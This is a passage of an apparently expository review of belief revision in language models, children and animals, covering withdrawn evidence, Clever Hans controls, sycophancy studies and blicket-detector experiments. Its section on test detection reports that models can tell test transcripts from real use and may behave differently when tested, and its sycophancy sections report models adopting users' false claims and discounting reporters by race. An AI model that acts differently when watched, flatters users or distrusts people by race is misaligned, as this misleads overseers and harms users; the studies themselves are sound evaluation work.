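Telling the models to reconsider helped only a little. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models. The two instructions that told the model to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the staying cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Instructions that only asked for a careful or accurate answer raised it by 1.4 points. These differences are rough because the runs without an instruction started from separately generated first answers.

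On the candidate task, the two kinds of instruction raised scores by 8.6 and 7.0 points. If a model treats a candidate as out of the contest, telling it to use the remaining evidence won't help much, because it will also leave that candidate out when it considers that evidence.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, worked much better on that task. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on correct answers to the second question, and every model then got at least 98.8% of the staying cases right on the candidate task. Qwen3 14B went from 17.1% to 99.8%.

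Little of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Training on the candidate task raised accuracy in the staying cases by 5.8 points on bAbI, 6.0 on FOLIO and 2.0 on ProofWriter, compared with 31.5, 36.1 and 53.2 points from training on each of those tasks directly. Some of the gain that did carry over may reflect models changing their answers less often. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 7.2% to 30.6% in the FOLIO staying cases but fell from 89.8% to 77.4% in the changing ones.

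A model could also easily master the candidate task without learning anything about withdrawal. The correct second answer is always the candidate with the highest score, so a trained model could ignore the withdrawal message and pick the largest number whenever the question is repeated. Some prompts contain an irrelevant list of numbers, but the second message never withdraws it. Withdrawing that list while leaving the priority in force would show whether a model uses this shortcut. In the table, candidate A starts with priority, and A and B have the two highest scores.

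| Rule | A loses priority and has the highest score | A loses priority and B has the highest score | The list is withdrawn and B has the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | A | A | A |
| Drop A and take the next best | B | B | B |
| Choose the highest score | A | B | B |
| Apply the rule to what remains | A | B | A |

### Blocking access to the evidence

A model might fail the staying cases because it relies on its earlier answer instead of going back to the evidence. To investigate this, Park and colleagues intervened on attention, the mechanism through which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they blocked attention to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both.

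For nine models on the candidate task, blocking the first answer raised accuracy in the staying cases by an average of only 0.9 points, from 51.3%. Blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. This suggests that the models were using the evidence and that their first answer was not the main cause of their mistakes. But the models again differed widely. Blocking the first answer raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 29.2% to 51.4% and lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 61.7% to 43.8%.

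On bAbI, blocking either the evidence or the first answer lowered accuracy in the staying cases by 7 to 9 points, while blocking both lowered it by 39.3. The models could apparently get much of the same information from either one.

On the logic puzzles in FOLIO, blocking both changed accuracy in the staying cases by only 0.2 points. This small effect doesn't show that the models made no use of the premises, because tokens in the withdrawal message and the repeated question could still carry information from the premises to the last token. The comparisons also used separately generated first answers and different software, so Park and colleagues treat them as descriptive.

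They also asked the models whether they needed to revisit the original evidence. The models answered yes at most 4% of the time on average without a withdrawal, and more often with one. On every task except the candidate one, the models reported less need to do so in the staying cases than in the changing ones. These reports don't show whether a model actually went back to the evidence, but they could help explain the errors if models tend to treat what they already have as enough.

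### What a withdrawal may suggest

A withdrawn statement stays in the prompt, so the model has to disregard it. A tester can measure how much difficulty this adds by giving the model the same task in a new conversation without the statement. If the model fails there too, it can't do the underlying task. If it fails only when the statement appears and is then withdrawn, the failure comes from how it handles the withdrawal.

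The prompt also still contains the model's first answer. In Kumaran's experiments, keeping the first answer visible made models less likely to change it, so its presence probably doesn't explain why so many models abandoned correct answers on the candidate task. It may have contributed to Gemma 3 4B's tendency to keep its first answer.

A model may also take a withdrawal as a denial, treating the loss of a reason for a statement as a reason against it. In one of the ProofWriter cases, Qwen3 14B and 32B no longer treated the statement as following from the premises, but they answered "False" instead of "Unknown". The candidate task can't detect this confusion, because the highest scorer should win whether the prompt withdraws the claim that A has priority or denies it.

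The parcel problem can distinguish an undermining defeater from an overriding one. If North's display was random (undermining) and there is no other evidence, the probability that the parcel is in A is 0.5. If North's report was false (overriding), the parcel must be in B. A model that gives the same answer in both cases fails to distinguish the two.

Repeating a question can also imply that the first answer was wrong, since people rarely ask again straight after getting a good answer. To control for this, the tester can explain beforehand that every question will be asked twice, and include trials where the second question follows an irrelevant withdrawal or no withdrawal. Park and colleagues partly control for it with irrelevant withdrawals, but they don't report a condition that only repeats the question.

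The wording of a defeater may matter as much as its logic. In the study by Sadhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B usually kept saying "yes" after a new fact had defeated its conclusion. On the candidate task, the same model was right in all of the changing cases. The tasks differ in many ways, but in the candidate task the model is told that a support has gone, while in the Sadhu task it has to work out what the new fact defeats. A tester could compare the two wordings directly by saying in one version that A's priority has been withdrawn, and in the other that it expired on Monday and today is Tuesday.

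In Sadhu's study, GPT-5.1 kept most of its defeated conclusions, so a stronger model may also have trouble with unannounced defeaters. Park and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 handle an explicit withdrawal.

### Warnings that don't identify a mistake

With the defeaters described so far, the subject learns which support for its belief is gone. Often, though, a subject learns only that its reasoning is probably faulty. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes an AI agent that correctly concludes from a program's code that the program has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns the agent that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error.

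The code is first-order evidence about whether there is a flaw, and the warning is higher-order evidence about whether the agent reasoned well. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do if the warning is misleading. Some hold that the warning defeats the justification the code provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion. Others hold that the agent should keep its conclusion and reject the judgment that it is unjustified. Still others hold that the agent can rationally keep both the conclusion and that judgment. A tester who counts every abandoned conclusion as a success assumes the first view.

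A practical argument for giving up a conclusion after a warning is that an agent usually can't tell a misleading warning from an accurate one, so it does best to follow a critic with a good record. Agolli replies that the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the agent's self-assessment can't use. If so, the self-assessment's overall record is a poor guide to how reliable it is when the two disagree.

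An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An agent reaches 100 conclusions, of which 80 are sound and 20 are defective. Its self-assessment rejects 18 of the defective ones and 8 of the sound ones, so it is right about 90 of the 100. Using other information, the agent drops 16 of the rejected defective conclusions and keeps 7 of the rejected sound ones. A rule that then withdrew every remaining rejected conclusion would remove 7 sound conclusions and 2 defective ones. Agolli suggests using the rejections to decide which conclusions need further checking.

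Testing how a model weighs a warning requires a warning of definite strength. Suppose the maintenance note in the parcel problem says only that North's display is random on one day in ten, and nobody knows whether this was such a day. North reports A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the parcel is in A, and with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 if it is in B. The report's likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9:1 to about 6:1. With South's 3:1 report for B, the probability of A falls from 0.75 to 0.67, so the model should still answer A but be a little less sure.

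## Separating evidence from the wishes and reliability of its source

People who supply evidence, unlike the scanners in the parcel problem, often want a particular answer. They also differ in how much they know. A subject listening to a person can pick up both information about the world and signs of which answer the person expects or hopes for. It should weigh the information by the person's reliability and ignore the signs.

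### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany who appeared to read, calculate and tell the date, mostly tapping out his answers with his foot. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the controls that revealed how the horse produced them.

Pfungst first compared how the horse Hans did with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who didn't. When the questioner knew which number was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly on 98% of 42 trials. When only Hans could see the card, he was right on 8% of 49 trials. Pfungst then tested Hans's arithmetic. He and Hans's owner, von Osten, each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad mood couldn't explain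 the difference.

These results show that Hans depended on the people around him, but they don't show what he got from them. To find out, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of his sight. Hans was right on 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and on 6% of 35 when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort didn't cause the difference. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number. Pfungst could then control the horse's answers by making these movements deliberately.

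Both controls were easy to get wrong. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know those four. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and on 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered around them. Hans was right on 72% of those trials, compared with 24% of the 25 on which he definitely saw nobody. Counting the doubtful trials as blinded would have raised his score to about 53% and suggested that he didn't need to see the questioner.

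### Keeping the expected answer out of a prompt

A language model can pick up the tester's expectations from the wording of a prompt, much as the horse Clever Hans picked them up from his questioner's head movements. Applying Pfungst's controls to language models therefore means that nothing in the prompt except the evidence should reveal which answer the tester expects.

The most obvious way a tester can give away the answer is through leading wording. A question such as "Doesn't this mean the parcel is in A?" invites a yes. The tester can instead write one neutral question in advance and let a program fill in the depots, accuracies and reports at random. The tester then doesn't know the answer when writing the question, so the wording can't vary with it. To check whether anything else gives away the answer, the tester can delete the evidence and run the prompts again. A model that still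 beats chance must be getting the answer from something other than the evidence.

A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" can also suggest to a model that its answer was wrong. In their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers in this way and found that accuracy fell. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a tester asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. The question is then four times as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one, and half of the challenged answers are wrong. As with repeated questions, the tester can remove this clue by challenging every answer and saying so beforehand.

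People who write test items knowing the answers can unintentionally leave clues in the items. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from infant research. In a 2007 study, infants preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top in the helping scenes but not in the hindering scenes. When they varied which scenes had the bounce, infants preferred the puppet from the scenes with the bounce. A later replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

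In a written test, the clue that should decide the answer may be longer or more confidently worded than the other. To prevent this, someone can write the clues without knowing which will be reliable, with the reliabilities assigned afterwards. This won't work when a clue's strength comes from its content, as with tasting almond in the milk. The tester can then show the clues alone to a simple classifier, as Chan and colleagues did, and rewrite the set if the classifier can predict which ones should change the answer.

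Parts of the prompt other than the evidence, such as a file name, a code comment or a worked example, can give away the answer, as Clever Hans's keeper did for the horse. If the model answers in its own words, graders should also be blinded to which version of the prompt each answer came from.

Pfungst also confirmed his explanation by giving the signals himself. A tester who suspects a cue can run a similar test by attaching it to the wrong answer. If the model then chooses that answer, the cue influences its answers rather than just correlating with them.

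### Signs that this is a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and answer as a good test-taker would be expected to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript got a more test-like rating than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models studied also differed enough between test prompts and real ones to score above 70% on the same measure.

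These results show what models can detect, but not how often they think about it unprompted or behave differently because of it. Li and colleagues also found that every rating model tended to score real conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by other models. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations, so Li and colleagues corrected for it.

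If a model recognises that it is being tested, that is less of a problem for comparisons between its answers than for single scores. The parcel problem looks equally artificial whether the better scanner reports A or B, so recognition alone can't explain why the model's answer follows that scanner. But a model that recognises a test might weigh evidence more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Testers can check for this by putting the same reports into an ordinary task, such as an email thread about a late delivery, and seeing whether the model responds to them the same way.

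### Informants who switch to new actions

Even with these hints removed, a subject still has to decide how much to trust the people who give it information. Blakey and colleagues tested whether 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs could learn that a particular person was unreliable. The subjects watched people indicate which of two screens hid a toy or some food. One informant was always right, while the other was right only half the time and so gave no evidence about which screen to choose. An informant who was always wrong would have been as useful as one who was always right, because the subject could choose the other screen.

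The informants first crouched behind a screen, later lifted a container above one, and finally made a sound on one side. A dog that stops following someone's crouching may have learned only that there is often nothing behind the screen where this person crouches. If the dog also hesitates the first time the same person lifts a container, but trusts the other informant's container, it has apparently concluded something about the person. Blakey and colleagues describe this as inferring an undermining defeater ("this source is unreliable") from a series of overriding ones (the empty screens).

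None of the three species treated the two informants differently. Subjects followed both less as the actions changed, with the steepest decline in the children. When the informants later competed for their attention, subjects chose the reliable one 49.8% of the time. They may have decided that everyone in the experiment was unreliable, or just become unsure what to do. They also had only six misleading trials to learn from before the last action.

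A follow-up, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, repeated the task with 120 adults, mostly students, who watched videos on a tablet. For half of them, a wrong choice produced no reward. The other half also saw a black X, and then the reward appeared on the other side. The adults who got this stronger feedback followed the unreliable informant less often, starting after only two or three misleading trials.

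Even so, 28 of the 60 adults who got the stronger feedback kept following both informants at least three-quarters of the time. When the informants later disagreed, these adults favoured the reliable one on an average of 3.8 out of 6 trials, compared with the 3 expected from guessing. Some of them had probably noticed who was unreliable but had no reason to act on it, because guessing would find the reward no more often than following an informant who is right half the time. With weaker feedback, 47 of the 60 adults followed both informants, and they later showed no preference between the two.

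A tester should therefore include cases where a reliable source and an unreliable one disagree. Before the unreliable source switches to a new kind of evidence, the tester should also explain why its earlier reports were wrong, because how far the model should extend its distrust depends on the reason. A driver who misreads depot signs because of poor eyesight may still forward accurate photographs, while one who invents reports may also send a fake photograph.

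### A competitor who may know better

A competitor's choice can be evidence even though the competitor isn't trying to inform or please anyone. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees chose a location, with or without evidence about where the food was. A competitor then made the opposite choice, also with or without evidence. The chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when they couldn't see what it was. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than in the reverse case (z = 2.02, p = .043).

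This comparison changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee that ignored the competitor's evidence might still switch more often when it had none of its own, because it would be less sure of its choice. Changing only the competitor's evidence would be more informative, but the abstract doesn't report such a comparison. The result is also only just statistically significant.

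### BASIL: the user's opinion against someone else's

Early tests of sycophancy, including the FlipFlop experiment, mostly counted how often a model changed its answer or became less accurate under pressure. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that some of those changes could be rational, because an opinion may be valid evidence. They therefore asked models for the probability of an outcome X, given some evidence, in three versions of the same prompt. One included no opinion, one said that a named third party believed X would happen, and one said "I believe" it would. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were acceptable in a given culture.

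The change from the third party to the user is their measure of sycophancy:

user effect = log odds of X (user believes X) − log odds of X (third party believes X)

They also asked each model for its prior probability of X and for how probable the evidence would be if X were true or false. From these they calculated the probability that the model ought to give by its own standards:

P\*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

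A model's Bayesian error is the typical distance between its actual answer and the answer Bayes' rule gives from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model assigns X a prior of 0.5, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false. It should then answer 0.75. If it answers 0.8 when a third party believes X and 0.9 when the user does, the user effect is 0.81, measured as the difference in natural log odds, and the error grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

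The table shows the average changes in log odds when the models gave a single probability directly.

| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If these are natural logarithms, a change of 1.16 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.76, while a change of 0.07 would raise it only to 0.52. The third-party condition matters most for interpreting GPT-4o mini's result, because about four-fifths of that model's total change of 0.40 came from being given an opinion, regardless of whose it was.

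Training that reduces a model's bias towards the user can increase the influence of a third party's opinion. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on answers that came close to Bayes' rule. Its user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model stopped favouring the user mainly by giving more weight to third parties.

The error measure is harder to interpret. Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy usually increased the error when a model's estimate was too high and reduced it when the estimate was too low. This is largely arithmetic, since raising an estimate moves it away from a target below it and towards one above it. The result does show that a model can look more rational because it is sycophantic. But the target does not reflect the opinion itself, so a model that gives an informed opinion its proper weight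 can also look less rational. The user effect also assumes that the user and the third party are equally knowledgeable, which the prompts do not establish.

### Pleasing the user or believing the user

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate the effects of approval and information in four recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The researchers took questions the models could answer, added a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but followed apparently credible outside sources much more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed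 their answer usually sided with the source.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that the models were working out how to win approval as they answered. Approval could still matter, because a habit of agreeing with users, learned from their ratings, could persist when no user will see the answer.

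A model that rarely agrees with users may also be discounting reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong, with the user or a credible source proposing the correct answer. Across these and the original questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may have been more confident initially, which would justify some of its resistance. However, when the researchers told models not to defer to users, without mentioning other sources, the models also deferred less to credible sources. Differences in initial confidence can't explain that change.

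Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tried to keep new information out of the user's message. They chose 349 claims on which users were unlikely to know anything a model didn't, wrote prompts that expressed attitudes without adding evidence, and had two other models screen out any that added evidence. Their score measures how far, in log odds, a model's expressed confidence moves when the user's does. At a score of 28, a user who seems 90% sure rather than 50% sure would move a model from 50% to about 65%.

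Among leading models, sycophancy scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user took the claim for granted and assigned a task based on it, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. Botas and colleagues used only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so the models should have questioned it. A tester who only asks direct questions could therefore miss much of a model's sycophancy.

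### The same report from different people

How a reporter is described can also affect how much a model trusts them. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, varied this description while keeping the report and all other evidence identical. The model sees a chip drawn from one of two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and another participant reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. Before using the report, the model must state how likely the participant is to be telling the truth.

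If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue, a red report from someone who is truthful with probability q has this likelihood ratio in favour of the red urn:

[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)]

Suppose 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, compared with 20% in the other urn. A red chip that the model sees itself then favours the red urn by 4:1. If the model instead gets a report of a red chip from someone who is truthful 80% of the time, the report favours the red urn by 0.68 to 0.32, or about 2:1. If the source is truthful only half the time, the ratio is 1:1 and the report provides no evidence about the urn.

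The participant was truthful 80% of the time, but the models weren't given this figure. Arnold and colleagues tried 22 descriptions of the participant and ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many answers were exactly 0.5, which discards the report. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, discarded 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% from people described as white. When it did assess the reporter, it rated people described as Black as slightly more reliable (0.85 against 0.81), so an audit of only those cases would have found no disadvantage for them. Among the other models, Opus 5 never discarded a report, and GPT-5.6 Terra discarded more reports from people described as white.

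Setting a stranger's reliability at 0.5 may be reasonable, since the prompt gave no track record, but it is a mistake to base that choice on an irrelevant description. The comparison therefore works without knowing the correct level of trust, because that level should be the same for both reporters.

Instructions made Luna discard even more reports. When Arnold and colleagues warned it, at low effort, that reports were sometimes inaccurate, the share it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for reporters described as Black and from 13% to 37% for those described as white. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded most reports from every group, including reporters with no description.

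Letting the model check the reports worked much better. In a version with twelve rounds, the researchers scored Luna's estimates and showed it the participant's chip after each round. Its trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76, with no reliable difference between reporters described as Black and those described as white. It seems to have used Laplace's rule, which estimates reliability as (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). The rule gives 0.5 before any reports and about 0.75 after eleven reports of which 80% are true. In four of the five configurations tested, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 by the last rounds.

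### When it is rational to defer to the user

A user may know things that the model doesn't, so moving towards the user's opinion can be right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a shift is sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image, the model moves towards it, and the model sacrifices sound judgment in doing so. To apply the last condition, a tester needs to know how far the model should have moved.

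The prompt must specify what the user has seen and how often they are right about such things. It must also specify whether their information is independent of the other evidence, since a user who only repeats the scanner's report adds no new evidence. It should make clear whether the user is reporting a belief or expressing a hope.

Suppose a 75% accurate scanner reports that the parcel is in depot B, so the probability that it is in depot A is 0.25. The user may also have checked the depots herself. If she did, her check is 90% accurate, whatever she hopes to find. Her hopes depend only on which depot is closer to her next appointment.

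| Rule | She checked, reports A and hopes for B | She hasn't checked, guesses A and hopes for A | She hasn't checked, makes no guess and hopes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer she hopes for | B | A | A |
| Agree with any location she names | A | A | B |
| Ignore her | B | B | B |
| Bayesian weighing | A (0.75) | B (0.75) | B (0.75) |

The tester should also run each case with the depots swapped. A model that moves to A in the first case is updating on what the user saw, even though it agrees with her and disappoints her.

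If her hopes affect what she reports, the model should take them into account. Suppose that when she hopes the parcel is at A, she reports A 90% of the time if it is there and 40% of the time if it isn't. Her report of A then favours A by only 2.25:1. But if she reports B, against her hopes, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.1, or 6:1 in favour of B. A model given these rates should therefore trust her report more when it goes against her hopes.

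## Causal learning tasks from child psychology

In the parcel problem, a scanner's report favours the same depot regardless of the other scanner's report. Causal evidence is often different, because a later observation of one object can change what an earlier observation showed about another. Developmental psychologists use the blicket detector to test whether children recognise this. The detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets look just like the other objects, so a child has to work out which objects are blickets from when the box lights up.

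### Same pairings, different conclusions

*Bayes and blickets*, by Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, describes a 2004 experiment by David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik with three- and four-year-olds. The experimenter put two objects, A and B, on the box together twice, and it lit up both times. It lit up again when A was on it alone. The children often said that A was a blicket but B was not, a pattern known as backwards blocking. Another pair, C and D, also lit up the box together twice, but it did not light up when C was on it alone. The children said that C was not a blicket and D was, which psychologists call screening-off.

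B and D had each been on the box twice, always with a partner, and the box had lit up both times. A child who only noticed how often an object went with the light would treat them alike.

A lighting up the box by itself is an undermining defeater. It explains why the box lit up earlier, so the earlier trials no longer support the claim that B is a blicket, but it doesn't show that B isn't one. C's failure to light up the box leaves D as the only possible explanation.

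The probability that B is a blicket depends on how common blickets are. Suppose a proportion p of all objects are blickets, and the box lights up if and only if at least one blicket is on it.

| Possibility | Starting probability | After A and B light the box | After A also lights it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a blicket | (1 − p)² | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Only A is | p(1 − p) | Possible | Possible |
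| Only B is | p(1 − p) | Possible | Ruled out |
| Both are | p² | Possible | Possible |

After the joint trial, the remaining possibilities have a total probability of 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). B is a blicket in two of them, which together have probability p(1 − p) + p² = p, so the probability that B is a blicket is p/[p(2 − p)] = 1/(2 − p). After A lights the box alone, the remaining possibilities have a total probability of p(1 − p) + p² = p. B is a blicket in only one of them, which has probability p², so B's probability returns to its starting value, p²/p = p.

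If one object in six is a blicket, the probability that B is a blicket rises from 0.17 to 0.55 and then falls back to 0.17. If five in six are blickets, it rises from 0.83 to only 0.86 and then returns to 0.83. The probability that D is a blicket goes to 1 in either case, because the box could not have lit up without a blicket.

D is certain to be a blicket only if the box never fails to light for a blicket. Suppose each blicket has only an 80% chance of lighting it, and one object in six is a blicket. If C and D light the box together once, and C then fails to light it alone, the probability that D is a blicket is 0.84.

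### What association can imitate

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known simple model of associative learning in 1972. It gives each object a strength and predicts the light by adding up the strengths of the objects on the box. After each trial, it changes those objects' strengths by a fixed fraction of the error in the prediction. With a fraction of 0.3, two joint successes bring A and B to 0.42 each. When A then succeeds alone, its strength rises to 0.59, while B stays at 0.42 because it wasn't on the box. When C fails alone, its strength falls to 0.29, and D likewise stays at 0.42. The model therefore predicts no difference between B and D.

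Later associative models can reproduce backwards blocking because they also weaken an object's link with the light when the light comes on without it. The children's different answers about B and D therefore don't rule out every associative explanation. But Griffiths and colleagues point out that the children needed only a handful of trials, while people in similar experiments have needed many more. An associative model can fit both results by using a higher learning rate for the children, but it doesn't explain why they learn faster.

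Sobel's team also varied how common blickets were. They first showed children that either 2 or 10 of 12 identical objects lit the box, and then ran backwards blocking with two new objects from the same container. The children called A a blicket nearly 100% of the time in both conditions. Four-year-olds were unlikely to call B a blicket when blickets were rare and likely to do so when they were common, as Bayes' rule requires.

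An associative model could start each object at a strength that matches the base rate, but the simple version would then update in the opposite direction from Bayes' rule. With starting strengths of 0.83, it predicts 1.67 for two objects together. The light counts for only 1, so when it comes on, the model lowers both strengths to 0.63, using the same fraction of 0.3. Bayes' rule raises both probabilities to 0.86.

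However, the right final answer about B is just the base rate, so a child could give it by ignoring the trials with A and B and remembering only that objects from this container usually work. Griffiths and colleagues therefore asked 60 college students to rate each object three times: before the joint trial, after it, and after A's success alone. The students used a disguised coffee maker to identify "super pencils", and the base rate ranged from 1/6 to 5/6. The average ratings correlated with the Bayesian predictions at r = 0.97, but someone who learned nothing from the joint trial and otherwise answered correctly would still reach about 0.92. Whether B's rating rises and then falls is a better test than the overall correlation.

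The age at which children can do this is also uncertain. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues found blocking in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds. The older children showed it equally whether they saw A succeed alone before or after the joint trial. Bayes' rule predicts the same conclusion in either order, but the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts blocking only when children see A succeed alone first.

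A tester can combine the base rates with screening-off to detect several shortcuts. The table shows whether each rule classifies B as a blicket.

| Rule | Blickets are rare, A lights the box alone | Blickets are common, A lights the box alone | Blickets are rare, A fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often B went with the light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assume one blicket per pair | No | No | Yes |
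| Use the base rate unless B was alone on the box | No | Yes | No |
| Bayesian weighing | No (0.17) | Yes (0.83) | Yes (1) |

This test works well in a prompt, where the tester can state the base rate and ask for a probability after each trial. A model that only repeats the published finding that children reject B will be wrong when blickets are common.

### How the sample was chosen

The meaning of an observation can also depend on how somebody selected it. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, tested this with infants about 15 months old. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

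If someone takes three blue balls from a box that is three-quarters yellow, she probably isn't choosing at random, since a random draw would give three blue balls only about 1 time in 64. She may be choosing balls that squeak, which would suggest that the yellow ones don't.

The likelihood ratio compares the hypothesis that all the balls squeak with the hypothesis that only the blue ones do. If all of them squeak, the chance of three blue balls is 1/64 whether she picks squeaky balls or picks at random. If only the blue ones squeak, the chance is 1 if she picks squeaky balls and 1/64 if she picks at random. If the two ways of picking are equally likely, the ratio is about 0.03.

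| Box | Blue balls shown | Likelihood ratio for "all squeak" | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | Three, taken by hand | 0.59 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow | Three, taken by hand | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow | Two, taken by hand | 0.12 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow | One, taken by hand | 0.40 | 82% |
| Mostly yellow | One, squeezed six times | 0.40 | 82% |
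| Mostly yellow | Three, shaken out of the box | 1.00 | 76% |
| Mostly blue | Three, visibly chosen | 0.42 | 73% |

The condition with six squeezes controls for exposure. Infants in this condition saw as much squeezing as those who saw three balls but still tried the yellow ball, so they weren't just learning to squeeze blue things.

Shaking the balls out made the selection look random, and more infants then squeezed the yellow ball, although the box and the three blue balls were the same as before. But the experimenter also shook out the yellow ball, which she had previously handed over. Infants may have expected it to behave like the blue balls because it arrived in the same way. The last condition in the table matched this detail, but it used the mostly blue box, where most infants would have squeezed the yellow ball anyway. To test this explanation, the experimenter could have carefully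 chosen the blue balls from the mostly yellow box and then shaken out the yellow ball.

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the Bayesian model's set of hypotheses is arbitrary. Infants might think that some proportion of each colour squeaks, or wonder how the experimenter chose the yellow ball. Davis and Marcus count 43 combinations of such assumptions and more than 7,000 reasonable models based on them. Their objection weakens the claim that infants make the calculation in the table, even though the model's predictions correlate with the average number of squeezes at r = 0.97. It doesn't affect the finding that infants responded differently to the same three squeaking balls.

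A prompt can avoid the objection by stating the hypotheses. Suppose it says that either all the balls squeak or only the blue ones do, with equal probability, and that someone has taken out three balls, all blue and all squeaky. The table gives the probability that the yellow balls squeak.

| How the person chose | A quarter of the balls are blue | Three-quarters of the balls are blue |
|---|---|---|
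| At random from the whole box | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At random from the balls that squeak | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The proportion of blue balls should matter only when the person selected squeaky ones. A model that responds to the proportion alone, or to the word "random" alone, won't reproduce this pattern.

### Learning what kind of machine it is

In the experiments with A and B, any one blicket was enough to light the box, which psychologists call a disjunctive rule. Other boxes follow a conjunctive rule and need two or more blickets together. A belief about which rule applies is a higher-order belief, because it affects what every later trial shows about particular objects.

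In 2014, Christopher Lucas and colleagues tested people's beliefs about the rule that makes a machine light up. Participants first saw training trials that suggested a disjunctive rule (one blicket is enough), suggested a conjunctive rule (it takes two), or left the rule unclear. They then saw new objects on the same machine. In a text version of this test, object A fails to light the machine on its own three times, and B fails once. A and C together light it, with or without B, and C is never tested alone. If the rule is disjunctive, C is a blicket and A isn't. If it's conjunctive, both are. These final trials are the same in each condition, so a difference in answers about A must come from the training.

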